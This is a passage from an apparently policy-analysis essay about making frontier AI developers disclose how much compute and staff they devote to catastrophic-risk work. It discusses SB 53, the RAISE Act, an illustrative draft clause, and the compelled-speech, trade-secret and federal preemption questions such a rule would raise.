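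The office appears not to have proposed any rule on additional reports. The steps that Spangler and EconoTimes describe concern its launch and registration. DIGIT could also recommend a spending item to the legislature in its first annual report, due in 2028, or sooner. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, says the office can propose laws as well as regulations. Edwards also calls Hochul's new interest in strengthening the act "a significant about-face", so a recommendation might be better received than it would have been a year earlier.

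### Why California needs a new statute

SB 53 gives OES one power to make regulations. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then follow the federal rules instead. OES can't use this power to require a staffing figure in developers' frameworks or to shorten the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

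The Department of Technology has a broader role, but its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider, among other things, whether an outsider can verify that a company is covered. That might lead it to suggest that companies publish their training compute, but not their safety compute, which has no bearing on who is covered.

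SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally. The Attorney General could cite this when challenging a vague description of governance practices. But liberal construction only broadens the reading of requirements already in a law, and SB 53 does not require developers to disclose budgets or compute.

A statute could come fairly soon. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Governor Newsom's September order might lead to a special legislative session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Safety spending is not mentioned in the September order's requests, as Kuang describes them, or in the three recommendations that the Governor of California published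 in November, although the recommendations would make automated AI research more transparent.

The obvious place to add a spending item is SB 27, which includes monthly compute reports. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, but it could take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration, written to show the choices a drafter faces. No legislator or agency has proposed it.

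> (a) Within 45 days after each calendar quarter ends, a large frontier developer shall publish on its website:
>
> (1) the percentage of its AI compute that it used for catastrophic risk work;
>
> (2) the percentage change in the amount of that compute from the same quarter a year earlier; and
>
> (3) the number of full-time equivalent workers, including contractors, who did that work.
>
> (b) By the same date, the developer shall send the Office, in confidence, the amounts of compute and money behind these figures, divided into testing, research and monitoring.
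>
> (c) "Catastrophic risk work" means testing AI models for catastrophic risk, research on preventing that risk, and monitoring models for signs of it. It does not include training a model.
>
> (d) Once a year, an independent auditor shall check the figures against the developer's records and publish a conclusion.
>
> (e) A developer that fails to comply is liable for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 a day, unless it made an honest error and corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

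**Unit.** The clause combines a share with the growth rate of the amount, because a share alone can mislead when total compute changes, and disclosing the amount itself would reveal too much to competitors. Say Harrow uses 20 million chip-hours in a quarter and gives 600,000 of them, or 3%, to catastrophic risk work. A year later it uses 40 million and gives 900,000, or 2.25%. Readers would see that the share had fallen but the amount had risen by 50%. A competitor could calculate from the shares and the growth rate that Harrow's total compute had doubled (1.5 × 3 ÷ 2.25 = 2). It couldn't calculate the total itself, but some companies would object to revealing even how much their total had grown.

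The denominator is AI compute, so that a company with a large search engine doesn't look negligent. Staff numbers are easier to publish as amounts, because a total headcount reveals little about any one project. But because only the total is published, Harrow could move eight people from biological weapons testing to cyberattack testing without changing any figure in the report.

**Definition.** The clause defines safety work by listing activities. A test based on purpose, such as "work done mainly to reduce catastrophic risk", would match the idea of safety work better, but an auditor would have to decide why Harrow had run each job. The clause excludes all training, which removes the easiest way to inflate the number and most of the gap between Harrow's 2% and 12%. This also excludes some real safety work, such as training a model to refuse to help with weapons. A company that thought this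 unfair could publish a second figure and explain it.

**Frequency and recipient.** Under quarterly reporting, if Harrow cut its safety team on 1 April, the public would see a lower figure by 14 August. With yearly reports, the cut could stay hidden for more than a year, and monthly figures would be very noisy because of training runs starting and ending. A quarterly schedule also matches that of the existing summaries of internal-use risk.

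California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on access to public records, so SB 53 ends with findings that explain its secrecy provisions. A new clause keeping spending information confidential would need similar findings. New York already lets agencies withhold company records if disclosure would substantially injure the company's competitive position. A drafter would also have to decide whether companies may redact the public percentages as trade secrets.

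**Checking and penalty.** An auditor, perhaps from California's new registry of AI auditors, could take a sample of computing jobs labeled "testing", read what each one did, and compare the headcount with payroll and contractor invoices. Under SB 53's present cap, four missing quarterly statements would cost a company at most $4 million if a court counted each as one violation. A daily penalty makes it more expensive to keep hiding a bad figure, and a statement 100 days late could cost Harrow $5 million. The exception for honest errors lets companies report an estimate without fearing a lawsuit over one mislabeled job.

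DIGIT could plausibly adopt parts (a) to (c) by rule. Part (d) is doubtful because section 1429 covers reporting and publication, and an audit involves neither until the auditor publishes something. Part (e) would need legislation because an agency can't create a penalty on its own. Until then, the act's existing penalties would probably apply to a missing report, because it would be a document that developers must publish or transmit under the act.

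### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak. Courts apply a fairly lenient test to rules that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the disclosure must be reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and not unduly burdensome. If a law compels other speech, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

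California's drafters would first study *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A 2022 state law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., which runs the platform X, sued. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that these reports made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting provisions probably violated the First Amendment. California agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

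A developer could argue that a safety report has the same defect. Harrow would have to decide which of its work concerns "catastrophic risk", and it might sincerely believe that its models pose none. The state would answer that Harrow only has to count activities the statute defines, just as a company can apply a tax definition it disagrees with. The sample clause is fairly safe because it does not cover motives. A clause that required Harrow to say whether its safety spending was *adequate* would be much closer to AB 587.

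In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked, pending appeal, a California law requiring companies to report on their climate-related financial risks, but refused to block a companion law requiring them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. A requirement to report safety compute would be more like the emissions law, because it would call for a figure rather than a narrative. The court gave no reasons, so its decision is only weak evidence that courts treat the two kinds of disclosure differently.

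xAI's lawsuit is closer in subject. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. In December 2025 xAI asked a federal court to strike the law down, arguing that it compelled speech, took the company's trade secrets and was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case went on. On the speech claim, the judge did not accept that the law made xAI express opinions about its datasets. That favors a spending report, but the decision was a preliminary one from a single trial court.

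None of these rulings binds federal courts in New York, which belong to the Second Circuit. In 2009, that circuit upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts, even though the restaurants objected to the message that calories mattered most. The case would be useful to DIGIT's lawyers, because developers would similarly object that safety compute gets too much emphasis. However, X sued New York in June 2025 over a social media law that resembles AB 587.

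### Trade secrets

The Constitution also forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given data to federal regulators. The company had a claim for data that the government had promised to keep confidential and then disclosed, but not for data that the company had submitted knowing the government might disclose it.

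Developers would prefer to cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and could publish the lists if that might improve public health. A federal appeals court blocked the law, despite the state's strong interest in health, because publication would have destroyed the value of the companies' recipes.

Knowing that Harrow's safety share is 3% would not help a competitor build Harrow's model, whereas a cigarette's ingredient list might help someone copy the cigarette. A project-by-project breakdown would be riskier, which is why the clause has developers report the amounts to the state in confidence. xAI lost the early bid in its case partly because it hadn't shown that its datasets or methods differed from those of its competitors. Harrow would similarly have to explain how a rival could use the number.

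A court that struck down a spending item would probably leave the rest of the law in force. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act are severable, meaning that one invalid provision does not void the others.

### Federal override

President Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025. Alston & Bird note that Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chairman to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's authority over AI models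 is doubtful, since Congress created it to regulate communications.

The task force could challenge a spending item using the speech arguments that xAI made. But Trump's order has not stopped the existing laws. As of December 2026, a year after he signed it, SB 53 is in force and New York is registering developers.

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order can't do. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would do this and also let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on 14 September that nobody had published a text. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said there might be another. No such law was in place by 18 November, when Newsom attacked Washington for failing to create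 any meaningful oversight and asked Congress to treat California's rules as "a floor, not a ceiling".

If Congress overrode state AI laws, the effect on a spending item would depend on the wording. If Congress barred only state laws that conflict with federal ones, California could probably still require developers to report how much compute they use for safety, because a company can file a state report and obey a federal safety rule at the same time. If Congress barred all state regulation of frontier models, it would invalidate the item along with most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

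The Senate bill might also produce some of the same information. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A secretary who doubted Harrow's biological testing could presumably ask how many people did it. The public would learn the answer only if the bill required its publication or the secretary published it.
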